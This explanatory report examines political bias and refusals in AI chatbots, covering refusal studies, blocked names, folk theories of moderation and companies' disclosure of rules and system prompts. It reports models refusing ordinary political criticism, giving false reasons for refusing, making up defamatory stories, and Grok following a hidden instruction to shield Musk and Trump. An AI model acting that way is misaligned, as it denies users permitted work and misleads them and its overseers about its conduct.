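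Most of this ranking suggests that the classifier had learned to protect groups that often suffer abuse. Rozado notes that the political results do not fit this pattern, because Democrats are not generally seen as a disadvantaged group. Insults about conservatives also scored higher than insults about Democrats, so the ranking did not split cleanly between left and right. It is still fairer to compare matching labels, and those comparisons favoured the left.

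OpenAI knew that its classifier overreacted to certain names. UnHerd (2022), in an article critical of the filter, quotes the company's paper on the problem. The classifier tended to mislabel sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" as hate, so OpenAI built extra training examples with demographic groups or random objects as the subject. These templates closely resemble Rozado's. His results suggest that the correction was incomplete or worked better for some groups than for others.

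An application could respond to a high score by blocking the text or warning the user, so a high score did not necessarily mean a refusal. Rozado did not test how ChatGPT itself responded to high-scoring text, and his results describe the classifier as it was in January 2023. In 2025, Dai and colleagues monitored OpenAI's newer systems, but they compared social issues, not parties, so their results neither confirm nor overturn his finding.

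### Leaders with laws against criticism

The largest recent test, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, concerns leaders of different countries. The Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026 and published the report that July. The test covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

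For each place, the Board chose four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government as a whole. It wrote seven requests about each target and sent each one five times to each model. Two requests were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), three were for yes-or-no opinions, and two were for material that justified or satirised violence. After technical failures, the Board had 13,524 replies. Software sorted them into refusals and completed answers, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

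On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and poems about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The models differed widely, as the figures for eight of the ten show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
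| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost identically, but it refused nearly a quarter of requests to criticise authorities in places where such criticism is ordinary politics, more than any other model in the table. The averages imply that the remaining two models, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, refused even more often, together averaging about 45% for the permissive places and 66% for the restrictive ones.

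Some models justified their refusals with rules they did not follow. When Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, its response included the sentence "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it wrote flyers against Trump and against King Charles III in all five attempts for each. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers against China's leader, Xi Jinping, giving the reason that it did not criticise world leaders, but wrote every flyer requested against Trump, Charles and Erdoğan. Every model that refused any flyer gave the reason at least once that it could not target particular leaders, but wrote such flyers at other times.

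Five attempts per leader is a small number, but the contrast is extreme. If a model had a 50% chance of refusing each request, it would refuse all five for one leader and none for the other in only about one test in 500. The model's stated reason for refusing is less reliable, because it generates that reason in the same way as the rest of its text. The Oversight Board warns that such reasons are not dependable accounts of why a model refused. A user who is told that ChatGPT may not criticise any politician therefore cannot be sure that this is the company's policy. The College Fix received much the same false explanation from ChatGPT in 2023.

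Caution about the law may explain the pattern, and some replies support this. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the requests came from Australia, where those laws do not apply. Safety also seems to matter. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for the permissive countries. Legal caution alone does not explain the result for Taiwan, which allows criticism of its leaders but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, perhaps because models associate it with disputes over China.

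The study is a limited guide to ChatGPT. The Board used the API with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, and wrote all its prompts in English. It did not request praise or compare politicians from rival parties in the same country, so the study cannot show whether any model favours Democrats or Republicans. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and one of the models was Meta's, but the Board reports that the company had no role in the research. Several AI companies did not immediately reply when Tang (2026) sought comment for the Associated Press report *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

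*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested more precisely whether refusals come from caution or from a political rule, by keeping each request the same and changing only where it was set. A model that refuses protest requests out of general caution should treat a march in China like a march in an invented country. Models from Chinese developers refused much more often when the setting was China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to criticise, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Similarly, the Board found that most models refused protest flyers more often than poems.

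In contrast, an earlier study, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), concluded that refusals did not differ across countries, because a model that complied often for one country did so for others. It tested older models and compared material belonging to each country. The newer study changed a single name in otherwise identical requests, which is a more sensitive method, so its result deserves more weight.

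*Poli-Bias* (2026) shows why a high refusal rate is not itself a sign of favouritism. Given paired prompts about international conflicts, GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, refused 21.1% of the prompts outright. But it split only 3.8% of the pairs, refusing one prompt and answering the other. Random refusals at that rate would have split about a third of them. The subject of the request seems to have mattered far more than the country named. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B refused a similar share of prompts, 22.2%, but split 18.0% of the pairs.

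### Refusal and omission

A chatbot can also protect a politician by answering but leaving something out. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) calls a refusal hard censorship and a selective omission soft censorship. The researchers use the word "censorship" without implying intent, which they could rarely establish. They tested 14 models from the United States, Europe, Israel, China and Russia on 2,371 political figures. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" and a name, in the official United Nations languages it supported.

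The researchers divided hard censorship into three kinds by probable source. An error message in place of an answer suggests that a separate filter blocked the text. An identical refusal in reply to many different questions suggests a prewritten message. A refusal in varied wording probably comes from the model's own training. This distinction can help identify which layer of a product caused a refusal, though a model may also decline because it lacks information about the person.

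To decide what an answer should have contained, Noels and colleagues compared the models with each other. If at least 80% of the models that described a politician mentioned a certain kind of crime, they counted its omission by the rest as soft censorship. With 14 valid descriptions, at least 12 would have to mention the crime for an omission to count. They applied the same rule to praise, such as mentions of contributions to human rights.

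Only 3.3% of the 156,486 replies analysed were refusals. The two Russian models refused most often when asked about Russian-born figures, and DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, so avoiding domestic politicians is not confined to models from authoritarian states. The Chinese company Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information, so counting only refusals would have made it look open.

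GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the study, omitted a widely reported crime for 9% of the 310 accused figures from developed countries outside the United States. This figure is hard to interpret because short answers leave out more than long ones, and the researchers did not adjust for length. Most of the models were also Western, so the consensus may reflect a Western view of a politician rather than a complete one. The study grouped politicians by birthplace, not party, so it does not show whether ChatGPT omits more about one American party than the other.

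### Whether chatbots now avoid criticising Trump

Since Trump returned to office in 2025, some complaints have reversed direction. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports fears among Democrats that the White House's order on neutral AI would tilt chatbots to the right. In 2026, people also claimed online that ChatGPT and Claude avoided Trump's name when listing the worst acts of American presidents. Claude, for instance, gave examples from Richard Nixon and Warren Harding but none from Trump.

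The evidence for these claims is weak. It consists of a few prompts that individuals typed into their own accounts, with no count of repeated attempts and no comparison with another recent president. The pattern also seems to have soon disappeared from ChatGPT. An innocent explanation is that historians have been writing about Harding's scandals for a century, so a model's training data contains many more settled verdicts on them than on the events of the past year.

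The Oversight Board's flyer tests are better evidence, and they suggest the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote a protest flyer against Trump on every attempt, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused a flyer about anyone. At least five of the ten models therefore never refused a direct request to criticise Trump in these tests. GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests, but that figure covers 20 targets in five places and does not show how the model handled requests about Trump.

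The most direct counterexample for ChatGPT comes from the conservative Media Research Center (MRC), which has the opposite complaint. Pariseau's (2026) article for the group, *ChatGPT Says Trump Is Greatest Threat to Democracy Since Hitler*, gives the chatbot's answer in its headline. OpenAI replied that this "shouldn't happen" and was not how it trained the model to behave, but did not deny the finding. NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* describes an earlier MRC test in which researchers told seven chatbots to answer in one word whether Trump and other leaders were good at their jobs.

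A campaigning group has every reason to publish its most striking results, so these tests are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT attacks Trump. They do refute the claim that it never does, since that takes only one example. A proper test of whether chatbots leave Trump out when nobody mentions him would have to repeat the same open questions many times and count how often each recent president appears.

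### Party bias or general caution

A cautious model should decline to praise or mock polarising politicians of any party, while a biased model should decline to praise one side's politicians and to mock the other's. By this test, the 2023 poems and limericks look more like bias than caution, at least for Trump and Biden. They do not show that anyone at OpenAI intended a bias. The difference in the classifier's scores for Democrats and Republicans also fits a party bias, though a small one, because there is no legal or safety reason to protect one party more than the other.

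Caution about law and safety explains the refusals to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia much better than partisan bias does, since neither king has an obvious place in American party politics. Neither of these explanations fits how Chinese models treat China's leaders well. A political rule is more likely, because Chinese regulations require providers to restrict content that threatens state power. Concern for living people cannot be the whole reason, since the MRC found that DeepSeek refused to judge both Xi and Mao Zedong, who died in 1976.

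*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) tested requests for false stories about British members of parliament. Three models refused often, none of them OpenAI's. They refused most often when the story was about a woman in the Labour Party and least often when it was about a man in the Conservative Party. Part of that gap may reflect extra care about abuse of women, which could be reasonable. The same models were also much more likely to refuse when asked to write as a right-wing person. That could be party bias, or the models may have learned to associate right-wing voices with the hateful text they had learned to avoid.

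An asymmetry can also favour one party without involving a political judgement. In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning for ActBlue, its Democratic equivalent. OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, reports that OpenAI called this a technical glitch. That is plausible, because a fault in checking web addresses could easily affect one site and not the other. But outsiders had only the company's word for it, and a Republican donor who saw the warning would have had good reason to wonder whether it was biased.

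## Why hidden filters lead people to suspect bias

Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that the fundraising warnings were a glitch, and people often argue that this kind of secrecy creates suspicion by itself. Users notice that ChatGPT refuses some requests and grants similar ones, but they cannot see why. Deliberate partisanship comes easily to mind as an explanation, and users have no reason to give it up if the company says nothing. A company with no political motive could therefore get a reputation for bias simply because it hides its filters.

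There is strong evidence that users cannot see why a chatbot refuses a request. It is less clear whether they often notice unequal refusals, or whether they would drop their suspicions if the company explained itself.

### Noticing an unequal refusal

Someone who asks ChatGPT for a poem about one politician would have to request one about another to discover unequal treatment, and few people would do that unless they already suspected it. Refusals also seem to be fairly rare. In AI Watchman, an audit by Dai and colleagues, no system refused more than 3.9% of the Wikipedia text. Ordinary political requests differ from encyclopedia text, so their refusal rates could be higher or lower.

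The softer refusals of newer models are also easy to miss. GPT-5 sometimes offered a "neutral" summary instead of the text, or a version that left out the parts it treated as a problem. In other cases, a model agreed to repeat a whole article but stopped partway and asked whether to continue. A user who got half an article about a politician might blame a technical limit and not suspect that politics was involved.

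Most people therefore probably learn about unequal refusals from someone else's screenshot, as they did with the Trump and Biden poems. Until somebody publishes one, a hidden filter may cause no suspicion. For example, ChatGPT could not print the name of Jonathan Turley, a law professor and Fox News legal analyst. Turley (2024) writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that people who asked about him had been getting an error message for more than a year when newspapers took up the story in December 2024.

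### The names ChatGPT could not print

The story began around the start of that month with a different name, "David Mayer". Users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name and displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response". Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* confirmed two of them through testing. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies internet governance and directs the Berkman Klein Center, called the result "as cryptic as Microsoft Windows' blue screen of death" (Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

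The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *3rd December 2024* that the API printed all the names normally. The block must therefore have been part of the consumer product, not something the model had learned in training.

OpenAI explained only one of the names. It said a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a reprinted New York Times report. OpenAI fixed the fault within days, but the other names still caused the chatbot to fail. A spokesperson added that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but would not discuss individual cases. When the Times asked ChatGPT, it replied that it wasn't sure what had happened. Its answer to The Independent, reported in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, was a vague list that included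 "data biases" and "incomplete datasets".

The filters most likely exist because ChatGPT had invented damaging stories about some of these people. It had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had been arrested for bribery. Hood took legal action and, according to Willison, settled out of court. ChatGPT had also accused Turley of sexually harassing someone on a trip that never took place, citing a nonexistent Washington Post article. A filter that stops a reply at the person's name would prevent ChatGPT from repeating such a story. But Turley never sued, and says OpenAI never contacted him. Zittrain says he did not ask for the block and does not know the reason for it.

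Without an answer, people offered their own explanations. Some users guessed that Mayer had made a request under European privacy law. Another, quoted in The Independent, said ChatGPT would be "highly controlled" to protect people with the means to arrange it. The cartoonist Ted Rall, who says the same thing happened to his name, saw it as retaliation. In *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, he blames "a capricious corporation that refuses to answer any questions".

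The partisan explanation came from the Media Research Center. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025) found that ChatGPT still would not answer the question "Who is Jonathan Turley?" But it wrote at length about Nina Jankowicz, who had led a short-lived disinformation board in the Biden administration, and called her an "influential figure". Because Turley and Jankowicz had taken opposite sides in arguments about free speech, the group concluded that ChatGPT seemed to side with her.

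This is a very weak paired test. It uses one pair, and the researchers chose Turley because they already knew ChatGPT would not print his name. Their article also mentions Zittrain, Hood (an Australian mayor) and Mayer (a drama professor who died in 2023). A filter aimed at conservatives would have had no obvious reason to include Hood or Mayer.

The episode only partly supports the argument about secrecy. OpenAI's silence left room for a partisan explanation, which was still circulating almost five months later. But the MRC article repeated Turley's account of the false stories, so its writer knew of an innocent explanation and still preferred the partisan one. Turley, the supposed victim, wrote that he did not believe it was retaliation and saw no reason to suspect a conspiracy, though he objected to having no recourse. He and the MRC writer had much the same facts, so they probably reached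 different conclusions because of what each already thought of OpenAI.

One reader who commented on Turley's column argued that Google's Gemini could describe Turley, so ChatGPT's failure to do so had to be an intentional attempt to damage his name. The filter was probably deliberate, but that does not mean its purpose was political.

### Causes that users cannot guess

The AI Watchman results include refusals whose apparent cause would be almost impossible to guess. OpenAI's moderation classifier labelled a biographical text about Joe Biden's family as violent. The text described the car accident that killed Biden's first wife and daughter. Someone who saw only the block might think that OpenAI was shielding Biden or suppressing him. Violence accounted for 81.5% of everything the classifier flagged.

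GPT-4.1 refused to repeat pages about American political figures more than any other category. It refused pages related to Joe Biden most often, followed by those on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. A Democrat who tried the Biden pages and a Republican who tried the Trump pages could each have concluded that the model was biased against their side, and they would not have learned otherwise from the reasons it gave. GPT-4.1 cited length for 69.8% of its refusals, including its refusal to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China. That article was long, but the model had repeated longer ones more than 380 times.

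The unannounced changes that the audit found are just as hard to interpret. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic had about ten pages, so this means roughly four more refusals. One reader could see the refusals as an attempt to hide criticism of Israel, and another as an attempt to hide Israel's point of view. GPT-5 and the moderation classifier showed no similar rise, which is evidence against a company-wide decision, although Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI might test a policy on one model at a time.

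GPT-5's new refusals on abortion that September came from only two of ten pages. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose soon afterwards, and the researchers checked this increase by sending the model four pages 100 times each.

| Wikipedia page | Refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88, plus 12 evasive replies |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | 0 |

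The model had not refused the page on anti-abortion movements in the regular tests. If the attempts are independent, a user who tried "Abortion" and "Anti-abortion movements" once each had about a 25% chance of seeing the model refuse the first and repeat the second. That would look like a bias against abortion rights, even though the model was refusing most text on either subject.

### How far one refusal should change someone's mind

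Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much suspicion an experience like this justifies. It compares how likely the experience would be if the suspicion were true with how likely it would be if the suspicion were false. Let R mean that OpenAI has a deliberate rule against the user's party. Let E mean that ChatGPT refuses to praise a politician from that party but praises a comparable rival. Then

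P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / [P(E | R) × P(R) + P(E | not R) × P(not R)]

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the user starts with a 0.2 probability that such a rule exists. If it does, the chance of seeing the one-sided refusal is 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.3, because bad luck or a quirk of training can produce the same result. After seeing the refusal, the user should raise the probability of a rule to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. This is more than double the starting figure, but the rule still more likely than not doesn't exist.

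Suppose the user tries a second pair of politicians, and this time ChatGPT refuses to praise the politician from the other party. The chance of this would be very low, say 0.05, if ChatGPT had a rule against the user's side, and 0.3, as before, if it had no such rule. The table shows the results of both tests for 1,000 imaginary chatbots.

| Stage | Chatbots with a rule | Chatbots without one | Share with a rule |
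|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Refused the user's side in the first pair | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Then refused the other side in the second pair | 9 | 72 | 11% |

The user should end up less suspicious than at the start. In practice, few people would see the second result. Someone who follows mostly like-minded accounts will see more screenshots like the first. Three of those would raise the probability to 87% if they were independent evidence, but they are not, because people share the refusals that offend their own side whether or not a rule exists.

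Secrecy mainly changes the user's estimate of the chance of an innocent one-sided refusal, set at 0.3 above. A user who can hardly imagine an innocent cause might put it at 0.1, and the first refusal would then raise their suspicion to 69%. A user who knows that a classifier can mistake a car accident for violent content might put it at 0.6, which gives 27%. Both are reasoning correctly from what they know. The starting belief also matters. With the chance kept at 0.3, a person who already thinks a rule is as likely as not would reach 75% after one refusal, compared with 43% in the original example.

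### How people explain decisions that nobody explains to them

The best evidence on how people explain filtering they can't see comes from social media, where companies remove posts and suspend accounts, often with little explanation. Researchers call users' own explanations folk theories. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 people whose posts or accounts had been moderated. A later study that West co-wrote cites this work as finding that these users often blame biased moderators and undue outside influence.

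*What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, West and colleagues, 2019) analysed 380 reports that users had sent to a website about online censorship between 2015 and 2017. In 108 of them, the user was unsure which post had led to the company's decision. Only half of the users were confident that they understood the decision. More than half, 214, seemed to offer their own theory of the company's motives, and 96 suspected that the motive was political.

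People with very different views had these suspicions, including Trump supporters, Bernie Sanders supporters, vegans and opponents of vaccination. One conservative blamed Facebook's young employees, saying they had learned to treat disagreement as an offence. A user who had written about women's suicide attempts suspected male moderators who were hostile to feminists. Facebook could hardly have been biased in both directions overall, so at least some of these users were probably wrong about its general bias. Suzor and colleagues conclude that the lack of clear information "breeds folk theories" and fears of conspiracy.

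The study shows that people who lack an explanation often invent a political one. It can't show how many would have stopped doing so if the companies had explained more. The reports came from people who felt unfairly censored and complained, yet even in this group three quarters did not allege a political motive. Some users distrusted the explanations they received. One person, suspended after discussing a debunked story about a child-abuse ring in a pizza restaurant, took the suspension as proof of a cover-up, and probably no notice from the company would have changed this person's mind.

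Secret moderation may be especially damaging to trust because people cannot rule it out. Tech Policy Press' *Shadowbanning* reports that nearly one in ten American social media users believe a platform has hidden their posts without telling them. Conservatives were overrepresented among them, but so were Latinos and people who are not cisgender. In interviews, such beliefs went along with isolation and deep distrust of moderation. Some of these users may be right, but they have no good way to find out.

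People probably react less strongly to a chatbot's refusal than to losing a post or an account, because a refusal does not remove anything they have said and they can immediately ask a different chatbot.

### Whether silence should count as bad news

Economists have a theory of why people might take silence as a bad sign. It goes back to two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's on warranties and Paul Milgrom's on good and bad news. Suppose sellers know their product's quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, and can prove it at no cost. If buyers assumed that every silent seller had an average product, a 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better by revealing their quality. That would leave only sellers with a 1, 2 or 3 silent, so buyers would lower their guess to 2, and sellers with a 3 would reveal their quality too. Buyers would then guess 1.5, which would give sellers with a 2 a reason to do the same.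 In the end, only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers can infer that silence means a 1.

Applied to ChatGPT, the reasoning would be that a company with even-handed filters would want to show them, so a company that hides its filters must have something partisan to hide. But the assumptions behind this reasoning do not fit OpenAI well. OpenAI may not know whether its filters are even-handed, since its own researchers were reportedly struggling to explain ChatGPT's refusals in early 2023. It also cannot easily prove its good faith to outsiders. Disclosure has drawbacks too. Explaining why ChatGPT blocked Brian Hood's name might have meant discussing a legal settlement, and details of a safety filter can help people get around it. A company with no political motive therefore also has reasons to say nothing.

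People also seem to draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. The informed players predicted the others' responses accurately on average, and these predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

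If ChatGPT's users are like these players, OpenAI's silence will not make most of them suspicious. This fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that most people who received no warning of bias had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. But the game was abstract and did not involve the party loyalties that lead people to expect the worst of a company. Users who have seen companies explain a series of embarrassing refusals may also have had the kind of repeated feedback that the players lacked.

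In the earlier calculation, a user who has seen one refusal puts the probability of a partisan rule at 43%. Suppose OpenAI would stay silent 95% of the time if it had such a rule and 80% of the time if it didn't. Its silence should then raise the user's estimate only to 47%, because silence is likely in either case. If companies without such a rule stayed silent only 20% of the time, the same silence should raise the estimate to 78%. Silence on politics is therefore weak evidence of bias in a company that explains little about anything, but it will look worse if competitors start to explain their refusals.

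### When the suspicion is right

Sometimes people suspect a political choice because a company did make one. According to Gizmodo (2024), Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings in February 2024 and apparently refused to draw white people, which outraged many users. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) apologised on Google's behalf and admitted that some of the images were inaccurate or even offensive.

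Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports Google's explanation that it had tuned Gemini to show a wide range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. Google also said the model had become "way more cautious" than intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group.

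If this account is accurate, users who inferred a rule against white people were mistaken, but they were right that someone at Google had made a decision about race that affected their pictures. They saw its effects before the company explained it. If Google had explained the decision at launch, the Viking pictures might have looked like a clumsy mistake from the start. People who objected to the aim of showing more diversity would still have objected, and might have done so sooner.

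The evidence of political filtering is clearer for DeepSeek. In AI Watchman, it refused about 31% of the text on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it instead produced text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Chinese law requires AI companies' output to reflect "core socialist values", so users have good reason to suspect political filtering, and a full description of the filters would confirm their suspicion.

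The same objection applies in part to OpenAI. Readers saw a left slant in its models' answers even when the answers were anonymous, so that suspicion does not depend on a hidden filter. If OpenAI published its own measurements of the slant, critics would have better evidence than they have now.

Bayes' rule also limits what openness can achieve. If OpenAI published enough to settle whether a partisan rule exists, the user at 43% should expect a 43% chance of learning that it does and a 57% chance of learning that it doesn't, so on average their suspicion would not change. Disclosure can reduce suspicion across the public only if people now suspect more than the facts justify. They may well do so when they suspect OpenAI of writing rules against one party, for which nobody has produced good evidence, but this is much less likely when they suspect that ChatGPT's answers lean left.

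## What AI companies disclose about their filters and political rules

A company that wants to address suspicions that its chatbot is politically biased can publish the rules the model should follow, the instructions it gives the model in each conversation, the categories of text its filters block, or the results of its tests. It can also tell users what caused a refusal when it happens. The table shows what an outsider can check from each type of disclosure.

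| What the company reveals | What an outsider can check | Best current example |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Whether the company intended the behaviour | OpenAI's Model Spec |
| The instruction given to the model | Whether the operator told the model to favour a person, party or source | Anthropic's dated system prompts |
| The filter's categories | Whether a block was about politics or about something else, such as violence | OpenAI's moderation classifier for developers |
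| Measured results | Whether the model treats two sides alike, if others can repeat the test | Anthropic's paired prompts |
| A notice at the moment of refusal | Which rule or law stopped this particular request | Meta's notices about removed posts, since chatbots offer nothing as reliable |

### The rules OpenAI has published

OpenAI released part of its political rules on February 16, 2023, the month the Trump and Biden poems spread online. In this extract from its guidelines for the reviewers who rated ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI told them not to favour any political group. It also promised reviewers clearer instructions about "controversial figures and themes", and said it was working on sharing demographic information about the reviewers as a group.

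An outsider could use this extract to show that refusing to praise Trump while praising Biden violated OpenAI's stated policy. But OpenAI had published only part of the guidelines, so a suspicious reader could still wonder whether another part contained a different rule.

The first Model Spec followed in May 2024. Its defaults included assuming an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the blogger thezvi. In February 2025, OpenAI revised the document to put more weight on the freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". Later revisions dealt mostly with other subjects, such as teenagers and mental health. The August 18, 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could affect their answers to loaded political questions.

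OpenAI's political rules had become detailed by the version of October 27, 2025. The model should answer factual questions from the best evidence (OpenAI, 2025). On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give context without taking a stance, unless the question concerns a fundamental violation of human rights such as slavery. It should present the strongest arguments for each significant view and divide its attention according to how widely people accept the view and how well the evidence supports it. These two measures can conflict when many people hold a view that has little evidence behind it, and OpenAI doesn't specify which should take priority.

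OpenAI says its model should generally argue one side of an issue if a user asks it to. Its examples include an argument that Stalin was a good leader (with a reminder of the millions who died) and a critique of OpenAI itself. The company also calls refusing to discuss a polarising subject "itself a form of agenda", because it favours the status quo.

However, the rule against avoiding controversial topics is only a guideline, the weakest of the Spec's five levels. OpenAI promises that personalisation in ChatGPT will not override any principle above that level, so the promise does not cover this rule. The fairness rule, which requires the same standards in similar situations, is a root rule and has much stronger protection. OpenAI's example is a mathematical proof that should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. Praising one president and refusing to praise another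 seems to break the same rule, although the example does not involve politicians.

OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) recommends the Spec for finding out whether an answer that "feels off" was intentional. The Spec can work quite well for this. For example, GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and poems criticising authorities. The Spec does not ban criticising governments and says the model should usually argue whatever side the user requests, so most of those refusals probably violated OpenAI's policy.

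Publishing the rules also exposes them to criticism. TechRadar objected to an example in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, in which a user asks whether all lives matter. The approved answer agrees, then adds that people who rejected the premise of "Black lives matter" have used the phrase "all lives matter." TechRadar predicted that some readers would resent the added context and others would find it inadequate. Publication let both groups argue about what OpenAI had written instead of guessing at it, though it did not settle their disagreement.

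### When a model does not follow its rules

A published rule is poor evidence of behaviour if the model often fails to follow it. OpenAI partly concedes this in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the Model Spec as a target, usually written for where the models should be within the next three months. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, then go wrong when the situation changes.

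The Spec also describes only the model, not the rest of the product. The filter that stopped ChatGPT from printing Jonathan Turley's name worked outside the model, so even a complete description of the model's rules would not have revealed it.

OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 prompts covering 225 of the Spec's requirements. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a median of 6 or 7 as compliant.

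| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Even GPT-5.4 Thinking broke the rules on about one in eight simple, everyday prompts that weren't designed to trick it. This result doesn't show how often it breaks any particular rule, including the political ones, because the test averages fewer than three prompts per requirement. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-5 Thinking got the best score in a test that it graded. The researchers checked the grading instructions against human verdicts, which should limit any favouritism, but they don't report comparing its grades with those of another company's model.

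The written rules are useful even though the model's behaviour doesn't always match them, because nobody could have counted the failures without them. But a user who sees ChatGPT refuse a request cannot conclude from the Spec alone that the refusal was a mistake, because a product filter or an unpublished instruction could also have caused it.

### Published system prompts and the Grok instruction

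A system prompt shapes answers more directly than a general rule because it is part of the model's input in every conversation. xAI's Grok is the clearest case of a visible prompt exposing political favouritism.

In February 2025, users of X found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. One user had asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to share its instructions. According to Euronews (2025), Grok replied that it lacked the data for a definitive answer but called Musk "a notable contender", then displayed the instruction.

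xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". xAI withdrew the instruction after the complaints. When Euronews checked, Grok answered the same question with "Elon Musk".

Grok had named Musk even while the instruction was in force, so someone who read only the first part of its reply would have had little reason to suspect that xAI was protecting him. Tests of Grok's answers might eventually have found the effect, but they could not have shown that a person had written a rule to produce it, as the prompt did. But the prompt did not show who had approved the rule, and outsiders had only Babuschkin's word that it was one employee's idea.

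Babuschkin said xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do, Windows Central reported. This openness led to a quick correction, but it did not stop xAI from writing contentious instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that in July 2025 the company told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and users accused Grok of a new tilt to the right. xAI's openness also does not seem to cover everything Grok reads, since Convovo's requests for voting advice included text that the researchers could not see.

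Anthropic publishes its system prompts more systematically. On August 26, 2024, it announced that it would add them to its public documentation, ITPro reported. Each prompt is dated, so anyone can compare the wording before and after a political event. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), for example, gives the text of September 1, 2026.

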